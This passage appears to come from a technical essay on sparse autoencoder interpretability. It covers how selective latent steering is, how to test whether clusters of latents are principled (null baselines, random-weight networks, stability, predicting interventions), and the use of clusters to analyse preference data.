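A selectivity of 1 means the target concept changed as much as all the others combined. The experiment covered 12 combinations of model, SAE type and degree of correlation in the training text. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of them and 0.62 in the other. The most selective latent in each combination scored between 0.61 and 2.74, so a few concepts could be steered fairly cleanly. Because the score divides by the sum of several changes, a low score does not mean any single unrelated concept changed more than the target.

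The effect of steering two latents together was nearly equal to the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.93). The researchers concluded that the latents act on separate subspaces but still affect unrelated concepts. Two clusters could likewise differ in firing patterns and geometry without giving separate control over the model's behaviour. The experiment changed only one or two latents at a time, so it did not test whether steering all ten or more latents for a concept would be more selective.

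### Four tests of a principled grouping

As with automatic supernodes, choosing the affinity, threshold and text in advance prevents an analyst from quietly adjusting them later, but it doesn't ensure that the choices are good. An analyst who had committed to a threshold of 0.20 for the driving model would have followed the rule and still obtained one useless cluster.

A grouping should give better results than a suitable null, which is a comparison that lacks the claimed relation but is otherwise as similar as possible. Li and colleagues compared their lobes with shuffled labels, which rules out pure chance. Birardi and Paulo's influence-matched control is stricter because it tests whether any equally influential features would have done as well.

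If the driving model's latents fired independently on 106,360 unrelated scenes, phi between two latents would typically differ from zero by only about 0.003. The thresholds of 0.20 and 0.35 are 65 and 114 times that, so links at either threshold are far above chance, though the margin is smaller if many scenes come from the same drive. Testing links against independent firing therefore doesn't help choose between one cluster and four.

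A network with random weights is a stricter baseline for a grouping method. If the method finds equally tidy clusters there, its clusters in the trained network are not evidence of anything that network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well.

An analyst can test whether a grouping is stable by repeating it with another seed, another sample of text or a slightly different threshold. Groups that reappear do not depend on one accidental choice, but they may still reflect an artefact such as feature absorption, which can be stable too. Instability is also hard to interpret, since a new SAE may just represent the same feature with different latents.

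**Predicting new interventions.** The analyst uses a group to predict what changing it will do on prompts that weren't used to form it. The prediction should include what will stay the same, since strong interventions often have side effects. This is the only one of the four tests that directly examines how the network uses the group. But success on some prompts may not extend to others, and a different set of latents might produce the same effect at another strength.

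Gagvani and colleagues intervened on individual latents of the driving model. They edited images to add stop signs or pedestrians or to turn traffic lights red, then compared each latent's response to the edits with how increasing that latent affected braking. The two had the same sign in 61% of cases, and their correlation was 0.17. This is modest evidence about single latents. The reported tests did not steer whole clusters, so they don't show whether the four clusters act as units.

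### Groups that only summarise data

Some researchers group latents to describe a dataset, which doesn't require them to claim that the groups are units of the network. *Anatomy of Post-Training* uses clusters of latents to predict what a model will learn from preference data, in which each prompt has two responses and a label for the better one. Single latents were often too narrow to describe a behaviour such as refusing a request, so the paper clusters latents that tend to fire together.

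They also sorted the response pairs by topic. For each topic and each cluster of latents, they measured whether the latents fired more often on the preferred response than on the rejected one. They then subtracted the average difference in the rest of the data, because preferred responses may be longer and activate more latents of every kind. They kept a result only if it had the same sign in both halves of the data. This check is lenient, since pure noise would pass it half the time.

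A stronger test was to train Llama 3.1 8B on the data and compare the predicted changes in the clusters' activity with the actual changes. The predictions explained 90% of the variance (R² = 0.9), or 58% when they were tied to particular kinds of prompt. The method also found examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model scored lower on a safety test after training.

For this purpose, another clustering that predicted the changes equally well would be just as good, even if it grouped the latents differently. The reported R² comes without a comparison to single latents or other groupings, so it is better evidence for the procedure as a whole than for these particular groups. An analyst can use a "refusal" cluster to find problems in the data without knowing whether the model treats refusal as one thing. To claim that it does, the analyst would need to intervene on the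 cluster itself.
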